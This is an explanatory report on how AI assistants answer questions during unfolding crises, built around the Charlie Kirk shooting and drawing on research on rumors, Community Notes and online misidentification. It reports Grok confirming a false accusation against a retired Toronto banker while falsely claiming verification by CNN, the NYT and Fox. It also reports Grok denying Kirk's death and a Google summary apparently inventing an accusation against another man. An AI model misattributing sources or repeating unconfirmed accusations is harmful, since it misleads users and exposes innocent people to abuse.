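# How AI systems answer questions about unfolding crises, and how they come to accuse the wrong person

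## The first hours of a crisis and how AI systems came to answer questions about them

After an attack, a killing or a disaster, many people now ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system what happened and who did it. The system answers within seconds or minutes, but police and reporters usually need hours or days to establish who was involved. Until they do, little information is available except unchecked claims, and some of the answers AI systems have given during this period have accused innocent people. Crisis informatics, the study of how people make, share and use information during disasters and attacks, is older than these systems, but much of what its researchers learned about rumors on social media is also relevant to AI answers.

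### The killing of Charlie Kirk

At 12:23 p.m. local time on Wednesday, September 10, 2025, a rifle shot hit the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk as he spoke at Utah Valley University. President Trump announced Kirk's death at 2:40 p.m. At 9:48 the next morning, the FBI published photographs of an unnamed "person of interest", meaning someone investigators want to identify or question, and it published clearer ones that evening. Utah's governor named a suspect, 22-year-old Tyler Robinson, at 8:13 a.m. on Friday. CBS News' *Timeline of the fatal shooting of Charlie Kirk* (2025) gives these times. The early hours of this case, meaning the time between the event and the first reliable account of who was involved, therefore lasted just under 44 hours. Robinson has pleaded not guilty, as DW (2026) reported, and a judge has set his trial for June 2028, according to Associated Press'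 *Charlie Kirk murder trial set for 2028 in Utah* (2026).

Police held two people on the Wednesday and released both. Videos of officers dragging away one of them, a bald man, spread quickly on the social network X, and soon a photograph of a different bald man did too. The photograph showed Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was there at the time. Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025), in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting*, found a post with more than 992,000 views that called him a member of the Utah Democratic Party and credited Fox News. Another post began "Authorities have confirmed", but Schenk (2025), in *Viral 'Michael Mallinson' Photo Does NOT Match*, pointed out that the authorities had released no name. The story may have begun with an X account that posed as a Fox television station in Reno, Nevada.

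Grok, a chatbot on X built by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts a public reply when a user tags it. Users asked it whether the story about Mallinson was true. One reply called Mallinson the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News." None of those outlets had reported this, according to *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. CBS News separately identified ten Grok posts that named a wrong suspect before Robinson's name came out, and a dozen that described Kirk as alive the day after his death. CBS did not say whom the ten posts named. Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's blurred photographs. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one and later warned that it looked AI-made.

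Other companies' systems failed too. On Thursday the X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, posted that Kirk "is still alive". Late that evening, a Google search for Hunter Kozak returned an AI Overview (a summary that Google's AI writes above some search results) that identified him as the FBI's person of interest. Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shot. By Friday morning the same search no longer returned the claim.

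A Google spokesperson told CBS News that "the vast majority" of queries on the topic returned accurate responses, and that the systems had possibly "misinterpreted web content or missed some context". That may well be true, but it does little to help Kozak. Perplexity's spokesperson replied that the company "never claims to be 100% accurate". Another Perplexity spokesperson said the company's X bot lacked improvements made to its technology, and Perplexity took the bot off X. X did not respond. Grok eventually posted that it had identified the wrong suspect, but by then the wrong name and face were already circulating.

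Mallinson learned of the accusation when his daughter phoned in a panic and begged him to delete his social media accounts. CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk* carries his interview with The Canadian Press. Strangers sent abuse to him and his daughter. He deleted the accounts and lost his connections to people around the world he knew through an arthritis charity he had helped found. A day later, his face was still appearing beside the accusation. People probably caused most of this harm, since the false claim appeared in thousands of posts, according to New York Times reporting cited in Daily Hive's *Retired Canadian falsely identified as Charlie Kirk shooter* (2025). But Grok also confirmed the claim to some of the users who asked it to check.

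A rumor is a claim that people pass on while it is still unconfirmed; it may turn out to be true or false. Misidentification means naming or picturing an uninvolved person as a culprit, victim or participant. Defamation is the legal wrong of communicating to a third party a false statement that harms someone's reputation.

### How the systems produce an answer

All of these products use a language model, a program that takes a piece of text, computes how likely each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts an enormous body of writing well. Its developers then train it further to give useful answers. Explaining the Kirk errors to CBS News, S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University said the models produce the most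 likely next passage and added, "It's not based on fact checking."

A model by itself has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing that happened is in the material it learned from. If that material ends in March and a man is killed in September, everything the model has learned about him comes from pages written while he was alive. Asked whether he is dead, it will tend to answer as if he were still alive. The answer will be fluent, because an answer based on old material reads just like one based on new material.

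Developers deal with this through retrieval. The system turns the question into a search, fetches current pages or posts, and gives their text to the model along with the question, so that the model can write its answer from that text. This now works well on ordinary news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which the best systems correctly answered more than nine in ten multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC stories. Newsrooms had already published the answers to all of those questions, but there was no published answer to "Who shot Charlie Kirk?" for almost two days after the shooting.

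In this report, an assistant is any AI system built on a language model that answers questions, including chatbots and the tools that write summaries above search results. An agent takes many steps on its own, such as searching, opening pages and comparing images, before it gives its findings.

### Three failures that look alike

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205* classifies the whole Kirk episode as one case of "false or misleading information". (Its description also repeats part of the rumor by calling Mallinson a "Utah Democrat".) That label covers different kinds of error. The systems denied a real event, they repeated a false name that was circulating, and at least one may have made a new accusation. These errors have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

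Futurism followed Grok's replies about the Kirk shooting over the first day. Grok first called the footage a meme video with edited effects, then said that Kirk had been shot at the university and that official statements confirmed his death, and by the next morning was posting that he was "alive and active as of today". A training cutoff could explain the denials, but a model working only from old training material could hardly have produced the second reply, so some replies must have drawn on fresh information. The others may have been written without a search, after a search that found little, or from the wrong posts, since conspiracy-minded accounts were claiming that the video was AI-generated and the killing staged. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, analyzed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering. Sundar thought that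 enough doubt online about the death could have affected the answers. The published evidence is consistent with any of these explanations.

Mallinson's case is different because the system had current material, and that material was false. A training cutoff doesn't explain the error, since a model's training would not have produced a retired banker in Toronto as the likely killer. Grok's reply repeated the name, party and state from the rumor and made them sound better sourced. The posts that fact-checkers examined had credited Fox News or unspecified authorities, but Grok cited three news organizations and called the reports "verified". It cited the same three in the reply that said Kirk was alive, claiming that "major news outlets like Fox, CNN, and NYT show no such event". Within about a day, Grok had cited the same outlets for a report they had not published and for the absence of a story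 they were all covering. It probably included the names because answers of this kind usually contain them, without having checked the outlets.

The accusation against Kozak may be an outright invention. News reports on the shooting had reason to mention both Kozak, as the man at the microphone, and the FBI's person of interest. A model that condenses several such reports into two sentences can conflate the two people, producing an accusation that appears in none of the reports. Google's remark about misinterpreted web content is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. CBS News did not report whether a web page had already accused Kozak, and if one had, his case belongs with Mallinson's. The difference hardly matters to the person accused, but it matters a lot to engineers because choosing better sources cannot prevent an accusation that no source contains. Checking each accusing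 sentence against its supposed source would catch it.

Retrieval reduces one of the other two failures but increases the other. A system without live web access cannot pick up the Mallinson rumor, but it will deny that Kirk is dead. Web access should mostly stop the denials, but it also exposes the system to the rumor. There is some sign that the industry as a whole has made this trade-off. An AFP report in Gulfshore Business cites a NewsGuard audit in which leading chatbots repeated false news claims at nearly double the rate of a year before. NewsGuard attributed the increase to chatbots answering nearly everything and drawing on live web searches.

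### Who sees the answer

The damage a wrong answer does depends on where it appears. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini answers one person in private, so outsiders learn of an accusation only if the user passes it on. A search summary reaches people who typed a name into a search box and may not have thought they were asking an AI anything. It can also disappear overnight, as Kozak's did, without a correction reaching the people who read it. An agent reports to the person who gave it the task, who typically sees a conclusion based on dozens of pages that only the agent opened.

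A bot that replies on a social network answers in public, in the same thread as the rumor. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, the first months after X built it into the site. In about 18% of the requests, users asked it to verify something. Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts, so most replies are surely harmless. Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them, is much slower. When a post did receive a note that raters found helpful, the first one arrived a median of 21 hours after the post, which in the Kirk case would be half of the early hours. For much of that time, the bot's reply may be the closest thing to a fact-check that a reader can find under the post.

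Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Renault's team also had professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. On these everyday claims, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59.3%). Wack and Warren studied requests from early 2026 and found that, among the doubted posts that got a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. If that is roughly right, people doubt true reports about as often as false ones, so confirming real events is about half of a fact-checking system's job. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest cited nothing. Naming a source does not guarantee that an answer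 is correct, as the reply about Mallinson showed.

This public record also distorts the picture of which systems fail. Journalists could search and count Grok's posts after the killing, but not millions of private chats, so Grok may feature prominently in the reporting partly because it is easy to check. The ten false namings that CBS News found also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many times users asked Grok who the shooter was, or how often it answered that the police had named no one.

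### How many people ask

Few Americans turn first to a chatbot when news breaks. *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 36% of US adults turned first to a news organization they prefer and 1% to an AI chatbot. More people use chatbots for news in general. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% never did. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share has since risen, and that 57% of those who ever get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

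*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among the youngest adults, the figure is 17%. Only 1% call AI their main source. Of those who use chatbots for news, 35% ask for the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable, which is close to what X users were doing when they asked Grok about Mallinson. News from chatbots is trusted by 44% of users and 17% of everyone else. Using generative AI to find information of any kind is far more common. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38% of people in a nine-country survey did so weekly, up from 24% in 2025.

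Many more people see AI answers without seeking them out. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to check whether a story is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns AI Overviews off for certain searches, particularly on breaking or developing news, and shows a row of news articles instead, though summaries still appear for more contextual searches related to the news. Searches about breaking news are difficult to identify, however, and the one that produced the accusation against Kozak was just a man's name.

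## How rumors spread and get settled in the first hours

In the hours after the Kirk shooting, many people wanted to know the shooter's name, and the police had none to give. Long before social media, researchers studied how rumors spread when people want information that officials can't provide, as in wartime, floods and earthquakes. Their work helps explain why a name like Mallinson's comes up. Later studies of Twitter (now X) give some idea of how long such a claim lasts and how many corrections a person or a program will find alongside it.

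### Why rumors form

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman gave the best-known account in 1947. They proposed that the amount of rumor in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) times the ambiguity of the evidence about it (a):

R ~ i × a

Allport and Postman's formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so it predicts that people won't trade rumors about something vague but trivial, or about something important that everyone already understands. An unsolved public killing is both important and ambiguous. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, noted that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship between the two variables, though he agreed that they were the right ones.

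Shibutani (1966), in *Improvised news*, emphasized the supply of news in explaining rumors. People ordinarily get their news from an authoritative source, and when they want more than it provides, they turn to one another. Anything that slows official news, from censorship to a flooded road, therefore encourages rumors. Shibutani described people in a crisis as solving a problem together after formal channels have failed them. Demand for news can build very fast. On December 14, 2025, the first reports of gunmen at Bondi Beach in Sydney came at 6:45 p.m. local time, and one attacker's name was trending in Australian Google searches by about 8 p.m., according to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*.

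The two accounts disagree about what a rumor is made from. Allport and Postman treated it as a message that people distort as they pass it on. In experiments of the kind they ran, one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. The account got shorter (leveling), kept a limited number of details (sharpening), and drifted toward what the tellers already expected (assimilation). Shibutani thought people often build a rumor from fragments, with no accurate report at the start, and that it can become more accurate as well as less. He cited Theodore Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific, where many rumors grew more accurate as they spread. The soldiers had reason to care whether the rumors were true, and they checked what they heard, dropped details that officials denied, and stopped passing reports through comrades who had proved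 unreliable.

Rumors can grow as they spread. Shibutani described a study of public excitement over the murder of a 15-year-old girl. People suspected a man who had hired her as a babysitter, then added stories about his marriage and his absence from a party at the time of the crime.

The disagreement matters to anyone checking a claim, because tracing a rumor back to its first version recovers the truth if people garbled a good report, but only somebody's guess if they assembled the rumor from fragments. Shibutani also limited his optimism to calmer situations. When excitement is mild, he concluded, people judge reports critically and pass them through channels they know. In a catastrophe, and the hours after an attack surely count as one, they relax their judgment, new channels spring up, and people act on reports that they would otherwise question.

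In a crisis, people tend to use gossip alongside official news rather than in place of it. The Disaster Research Center surveyed 1,042 households in Memphis in 1990, after Iben Browning had predicted an imminent earthquake. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) reports that use of formal and informal sources went together, as Shibutani had predicted. Bordia and Difonzo, in *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet*, followed 14 rumors through online discussion groups and saw people trying to make sense of a situation together.

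Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington have turned these ideas into a checklist for predicting which rumors will spread. Their essay, *Rumors Have Rules* (2023), keeps importance and ambiguity and adds other factors, including distrust of official information, novelty, repetition and the chance for bystanders to take part. They prefer the word "rumor" to "misinformation" partly because a responder can use it when no one yet knows whether the claim is true, as is nearly always the case in the early hours.

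### Three false rumors after the Boston Marathon bombing

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon at 2:49 p.m. on April 15, 2013, killing three people and injuring 264. The FBI named the suspects, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, about 88 hours later, at 6:45 a.m. on April 19. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) used the event to test whether software could detect false rumors by looking for posts that questioned them. Mendoza and colleagues had suggested this method after finding that Twitter users questioned false rumors more often than true ones following the 2010 earthquake in Chile.

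Starbird's team collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts by filtering on words such as "boston" and "bomb". More than half were retweets. The team picked three false rumors, searched for each by keyword, and read every distinct tweet the search returned. They coded each as misinformation, correction or other (unrelated or unclear), then applied the code to all its copies.

| False rumor | Posts spreading it | Corrections | False posts per correction |
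|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 |
| US special forces or security contractors planted the bombs | 3,793 | 212 | 18 |
| Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 |

The rumor about the girl began after NBC News correctly announced, at about 6:30 p.m., that an eight-year-old spectator had died. Some 45 minutes later a Twitter user wrote of an eight-year-old girl running in the race, and within minutes another user added a photograph of an unrelated child. The first user's change fits Allport and Postman's theory, which predicts that reports shift toward a more affecting story. The theory explains less about the photograph, which was a deliberate hoax. Corrections peaked within roughly the same hour as the false posts, but at a small fraction of the volume, and they faded sooner. The false version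 continued at a low level, and hardly anyone corrected it.

The rumor about special forces is closer to Shibutani's account. People compared photographs of the crowd with FBI images of an exploded backpack and singled out two men in matching clothes. The rumor peaked at the start, persisted, and resurfaced even after police had identified the Tsarnaevs. The people correcting it mostly criticized the speculation among themselves, apart from the conversation where it was spreading.

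Tripathi's case matters most here because the rumor accused a real person by name. The FBI released photographs of two unnamed suspects at 5:10 p.m. on April 18. At 7:39 p.m. a former classmate of Tripathi's tweeted that he resembled one of them, and users of the discussion site Reddit took up the idea. From 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., posts linking him to the bombing appeared at a rate of one to three a minute, most of them openly speculative. Then two users falsely wrote that the Boston police had identified him by name, one of them crediting a police scanner. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., the number of posts per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690, and some established media outlets joined in.

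A resemblance that had drawn modest interest for hours got much more attention once somebody cited an authority to support it. The posts about Mallinson that credited Fox News or began "Authorities have confirmed" gave the rumor the same kind of support, as did Grok when it called the reports verified.

Corrections of the Tripathi rumor increased steadily and had begun to overtake the false posts before the FBI named the Tsarnaevs about four hours later. The data has gaps, so the rumor's decline can't be fully traced, but the announcement stopped its spread within a few hours. People kept posting corrections long afterward, many of them about the lessons of speculating. Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing, but his body wasn't found until April 23.

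The ratios in the table are rough. Starbird's team chose prominent rumors, which presumably had already spread further than their corrections, and the keyword searches will have missed some corrections. A tweet saying that no child runner had died could easily leave out the word "girl". The counts also measure posts rather than readers. But even if the searches missed half of the corrections, false posts about the girl would still have outnumbered corrections by more than 20 to 1.

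### Why popular and verified accounts were a poor guide

Aditi Gupta, Hemank Lamba and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru also studied the Boston Marathon bombing, collecting nearly 8 million tweets. They classed 29% of the most viral content as rumor or fakery, about half as opinion and general comment, and 20% as accurate information. About three in five of the viral items that made a factual claim were therefore false. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* (2013) mistakenly applied the percentages to all the tweets, though most tweets never go viral.

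Gupta's team found that the users spreading the false content included many with large followings and many whom Twitter had verified, so neither trait is a reliable sign that a post is true.

For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016), Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues worked with journalists who followed nine news stories as they happened. Five were breaking events, including the 2014 siege of a Sydney café and the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The journalists marked which widely shared tweets had introduced rumors, and later whether each rumor proved true. Paid annotators then labeled each of the 4,842 tweets in 330 conversations as supporting the rumor, denying it, asking for more information or merely commenting.

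The team ranked accounts by their ratio of followers to accounts followed. Of the top 42, 38 belonged to news organizations. Accounts with high ratios tended to support rumors, whether or not the rumors later proved true, and usually quoted an outside source. Denials came more from accounts with low ratios, again regardless of the truth. Newsrooms were under pressure to publish, so they quoted what was available. A program that gave more weight to big accounts would therefore have favored whatever rumors were circulating.

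The presence of evidence in a post doesn't help distinguish true rumors from false ones. In the median false rumor, 89% of tweets offered some kind of evidence while the rumor was still unresolved, compared with 85% in the median true one. Much of this evidence was a link or a quotation, which may only lead to someone else repeating the claim. How confidently people wrote didn't separate true rumors from false ones either.

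### How long rumors take to settle

Where they could, the journalists working with Zubiaga also identified the tweet that settled each rumor. They measured the delay from the rumor's first tweet, not from the event. The median true rumor took about 2 hours to settle, and the median false one took more than 14. The great majority of true rumors were settled within 5 hours, while many false ones were still open after 10.

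The gap makes sense because a rumor can be easier to confirm than to disprove. One person with direct knowledge can confirm that a gunman has taken hostages, but police may have to search a whole building to show that there was no second gunman, and a careful official will say nothing until they finish.

The medians cover only rumors whose resolution the researchers could see. Of the 330 conversations, 159 were about rumors that proved true, 68 were about false ones, and 103 were about rumors that nobody ever confirmed or refuted. Of the 227 with a known outcome, the journalists found a tweet settling the rumor in only 129, and many of these conversations were about the same few stories. The typical wait is probably longer than the medians suggest.

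Before a rumor was confirmed or debunked, users mostly supported it. Early tweets supporting an unverified rumor drew more retweets than any other kind, in a burst that faded within 20 minutes, and denials drew the fewest. In all five breaking events, more than half of the retweets shared claims that were still unverified, including 96% for *Charlie Hebdo*. True rumors attracted slightly more support than false ones at this stage, but the difference was too small to tell them apart.

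Support for rumors fell once the truth was known, whether they were true or false. Zubiaga's team suggest that people who accept a confirmation have no reason to keep repeating it, which leaves the skeptics more prominent. Some of the medians printed for this measure are negative, which is impossible for a share of posts, so only the direction of the change is safe to use. A simpler count of stories also shows support falling. Denials outnumbered supporting posts only for false rumors that someone had already debunked.

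### When crowds correct themselves

Other studies found crowds better at correcting false rumors. After the Chilean earthquake, researchers counted about one debunking tweet for every tweet supporting a false rumor, a far better ratio than any of the three in Boston. Procter and colleagues reached similar conclusions about false rumors during the 2011 riots in England, though they warned that correction could be slow. Takayasu and colleagues studied a rumor after the 2011 Japanese earthquake that rain might carry harmful chemicals, and found that it spread less once correcting tweets appeared. Zubiaga and colleagues reviewed this work and called the overall evidence inconclusive.

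The findings may conflict partly because each team chose different rumors. In all these cases, though, crowds seem to correct a rumor when somebody can supply a fact that settles it and that fact reaches the people repeating the rumor. During the English riots, anyone with a view of the Thames could check the rumor that the London Eye, the big wheel beside the river, was on fire. Caplow's soldiers could ask an officer. People on Twitter couldn't see for themselves whether Sunil Tripathi had planted a bomb, and the most effective correction came from the FBI.

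An official statement can weaken a rumor without the help of a crowd. Allport found that 69% of a group of students believed the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had admitted. President Roosevelt then addressed the subject, and five days after the first survey the figure in a similar group was 46%. Nearly half of the students still didn't believe the official account. The Boston rumor about special forces also persisted after the bombers were identified, as one would expect of a rumor that accuses the government itself.

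### Community Notes in recent crises

X has since organized crowd correction into Community Notes, which shows a volunteer's note only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. This makes it easy to measure how long crowd correction takes. Bobek and colleagues' median of 21 hours came from posts on which people had consulted Grok. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) found a median of 15.6 hours across English-language posts with visible notes from March 2024 to March 2025, and an earlier study found a median of 14.3 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, gives an average of 15 hours and adds that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by then.

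*Better with Experience* (2026) reports that it took a median of 6 to 7 hours for someone to write a note on a health post, and another 6 to 7 hours for the note to receive a verdict. Raters found only about 10% of the notes helpful.

Few false posts during crises have received notes. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, which together had more than 111 million views. Five of the posts had visible notes, which appeared after a median of 46 hours. Of 50 popular posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, just over 20% received a note. Both samples are small, but the second covers the kind of claim that harmed Mallinson.

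False claims about the killing of three children in Southport helped set off riots in Britain that summer. Full Fact's *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* reports that the think tank Demos found only 4.6% of the Community Notes in its dataset were visible to the public during the riots. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* quotes Demos's conclusion that the notes "failed to mitigate the harmful, inaccurate information that fuelled the crisis".

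A shortage of volunteers can't fully explain why false posts go uncorrected. After the Bondi Beach attack, false posts claimed that the bystander who had disarmed a gunman was an IT specialist called Edward Crabtree, and Grok repeated the story. The bystander was Ahmed al-Ahmed, a Muslim immigrant. By about 11 p.m., little more than four hours after the attack, a television network had identified him and experts had exposed the website behind the Crabtree story as fake. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* counted 358 notes on the subject over three days, including more than 11% of all notes written on the first day. Plenty of people were willing to write corrections, but X's rules also require agreement between people who normally disagree, and many users were disputing the bystander's identity because he was a Muslim immigrant.

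AI now writes many of the Community Notes on X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of helpful notes has risen by 86% since X opened the program to AI writers in September 2025. Their own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, it proposed one first 60% of the time. It seems well designed for fast-moving stories. When a post is very new, it can try again after 45 minutes, and if a note has not yet won approval, it can rewrite the note after one hour and again after three.

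Some AI writers are slower. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of another AI writer, human-written notes that won approval did so in a median of 5.9 hours, faster than the AI's. AI-written notes also still have to wait for ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings, and 54% of the notes without a verdict have fewer.

The program's AI writer drafts its notes with versions of Grok, and it finds some of the posts it writes about through users' requests for Grok to check them. If Grok's reply and a proposed note agree, they may share the same mistake, so it is risky to count them as two separate opinions. Human raters still decide which notes appear, so a published note is better evidence than a proposed one.

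Notes do help when they arrive. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues that found reposts fell 46% after X attached a note.

### What a system would find at hour one, hour six and hour twenty-four

None of these researchers tested an AI system searching the web during a crisis. Applying their findings to such a system requires inference, and most of the figures come from Twitter as it was a decade ago.

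In the first hour, an AI system would find many people repeating claims and very few correcting them. Agreement between posts would reflect little more than how exciting a claim was, and favoring large accounts would make the system's judgments even less accurate. It should do better at judging whether the event happened at all, because true reports tend to be confirmed before false ones are debunked.

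A rumor that is still unconfirmed at hour six is more likely to be false than one that is unconfirmed at hour one, because true rumors tend to be settled sooner. Among rumors with a known outcome, Zubiaga's team found 159 true and 68 false, so 30% were false. Suppose rumors start in those proportions, and by hour six people have confirmed 90% of the true ones and debunked 20% of the false ones. The 90% and 20% figures are invented, though they roughly fit the published delays. About 16 true rumors and 54 false ones would remain open, so 77% of the unconfirmed rumors would be false. A system that treated an unconfirmed claim the same way at hour six as at hour one would miss this change.

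This reasoning works badly for a culprit's name. Police may know a name and withhold it, so even a correct one can stay unconfirmed far longer than most true rumors. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that the authorities in the Kirk case arrested Robinson after about 33 hours. Utah's governor named him about 11 hours after that. At hour six, the lack of confirmation is weak evidence about whether a circulating name is right, but it is still an excellent reason not to repeat the name.

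After 24 hours, good corrections of many false rumors should exist, but the system would have to find them among far more uncorrected posts. Counting pages would still favor the false version. A missing Community Note would mean almost nothing, because so few false posts get one. True stories would also still contain outdated details. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) describes a language model that correctly recalled the 12 deaths in the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. But when asked whether a tweet that put the number at 10 was spreading a rumor, it answered no, because the attack was real.

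Rumors may also depend less on the time since the attack than on the time since investigators last released a partial clue. The rumor about Tripathi began about 77 hours after the Boston bombs, but only two and a half hours after the FBI released photographs without names. Google's summary accused Kozak on the evening of the day the FBI first published its pictures of an unnamed person of interest. A picture without a name makes the question of who did it more urgent without making the answer any clearer, which should produce more rumor under Allport and Postman's formula. If so, a system should go back to treating names as it did in the first hour whenever investigators release a partial clue.

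## When amateurs investigate: wrong names and useful tips

Strangers on the internet sometimes try to identify an unnamed suspect from a picture. In three well-documented cases, they accused a student who had nothing to do with the crime. In 2013, Reddit and Twitter users misidentified Sunil Tripathi, 22, as one of the Boston Marathon bombers. In April 2024, after a man stabbed six people to death in a shopping center at Bondi Junction in Sydney (a different attack from the one at Bondi Beach), X users accused Benjamin Cohen, 20. In December 2025, after a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, influencers accused Mustapha Kharbouch, a student there.

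All three crowds went wrong in much the same way. People looked for someone who fitted a vague description and treated a coincidence as proof. Large accounts repeated the name, and then a newsroom or someone with official standing did too. But in the Brown case, a Reddit post also led police to the gunman.

### Finding someone who fits

After a former schoolmate remarked on the likeness, Reddit users put Tripathi's picture beside the FBI's. The blog Angry Asian Man noted in *Sunil Tripathi is still missing. And is not a bombing suspect* (2013) that the resemblance was vague and the photographs were poor. Some people in the Reddit thread disagreed with the match.

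Even a good resemblance is weak evidence when someone has found it by searching through many pictures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a blurred photograph resembles one young man in 2,000, and that the searchers have pictures of 400,000 young men. About 200 of them would fit, and at most one is the culprit, so without other evidence a match has at best a 1 in 200 chance of being right. A larger crowd can look through more pictures and find a closer lookalike, even if the culprit's picture isn't among them.

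The police images from Providence gave amateurs even less to compare, because the man was wearing a mask. Two days after the shooting, an X account called 0hour1 posted Kharbouch's picture beside one of them. The posts got hundreds of thousands of views, according to *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025). Other users said that Kharbouch's walk matched the suspect's. The researcher Renée DiResta, in *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine*, quotes one claim of a "97.8% gait match". She adds that a few weeks earlier the news site The Blaze had used the same method to wrongly accuse a former police officer of being the January 6 pipe bomber. Such a precise figure is meaningless unless somebody has tested how often the method matches two strangers.

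Cohen's accusers started with a name and then looked for a person. Nguyen and Workman (2024), in *Benjamin Cohen was falsely accused of the Bondi Junction stabbings*, traced the name to an account with 37 followers. At 6:59 p.m. on the day of the attack, it posted an "unconfirmed report" that the attacker was a "radical Jew" called Benjamin Cohen. Forty minutes earlier, a senior police officer had told reporters he did not know who the attacker was. Nobody has established where the name came from, though Cohen's family believes whoever started the story deliberately chose a Jewish name. That night, the pro-Kremlin influencer Simeon Boikov posted the LinkedIn page of a real Benjamin Cohen. He then put Cohen's photograph next to one of the attacker, who was twice Cohen's age, and asked his followers whether they were the same man.

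A correct name can also lead to the wrong person. Police detained and later released a military veteran after the Brown shooting. When the media reported his name, social media users shared photographs of another man with the same name, according to FOX41 Yakima's *Misinformation complicated Brown University shooting probe*. Officials also warned that AI-enhanced versions of the police images could lead to more misidentifications.

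### Taking a coincidence as proof

Many young men must have looked something like the FBI's photographs, and Tripathi probably stood out because he was missing. His disappearance had nothing to do with the bombing. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) reports that he had killed himself on March 16, the day he vanished.

In Kharbouch's case, the supposed proof was that several Brown University web pages mentioning the student had disappeared. End Wokeness, an X account with nearly 4 million followers, asked why the university had scrubbed its website. The influencers Benny Johnson and Laura Loomer pointed out the missing pages to millions more, and Loomer called it a cover-up. Muslim Advocates (2025), one of the groups representing Kharbouch, said the pages came down after the online accusations, as a standard precaution for anyone whose personal details strangers are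 spreading. If so, the accusations led to the removal that people then cited as proof, but Cercone could not establish when the pages were removed.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, explains why the missing pages were worth so little:

odds of guilt after the discovery = odds before × (chance the pages vanish if the person is guilty ÷ chance they vanish if the person is innocent but publicly accused)

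A university would probably hide the pages of any student who was getting death threats. If the chance of that is 80% whether the student is guilty or innocent, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and hiding the pages does not change the odds of guilt. People who saw a cover-up were in effect comparing Kharbouch with a student nobody had accused, whose pages would almost certainly have stayed up.

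Innocent people often hide when strangers accuse them. DiResta describes another young man, apparently the veteran's namesake, who took down his LinkedIn page, which convinced a few influencers that he was guilty. Tripathi's family had set up a Facebook page to find him, but took it down shortly after 10 p.m. on the night of the rumor because it was filling with hateful posts, according to WGBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013).

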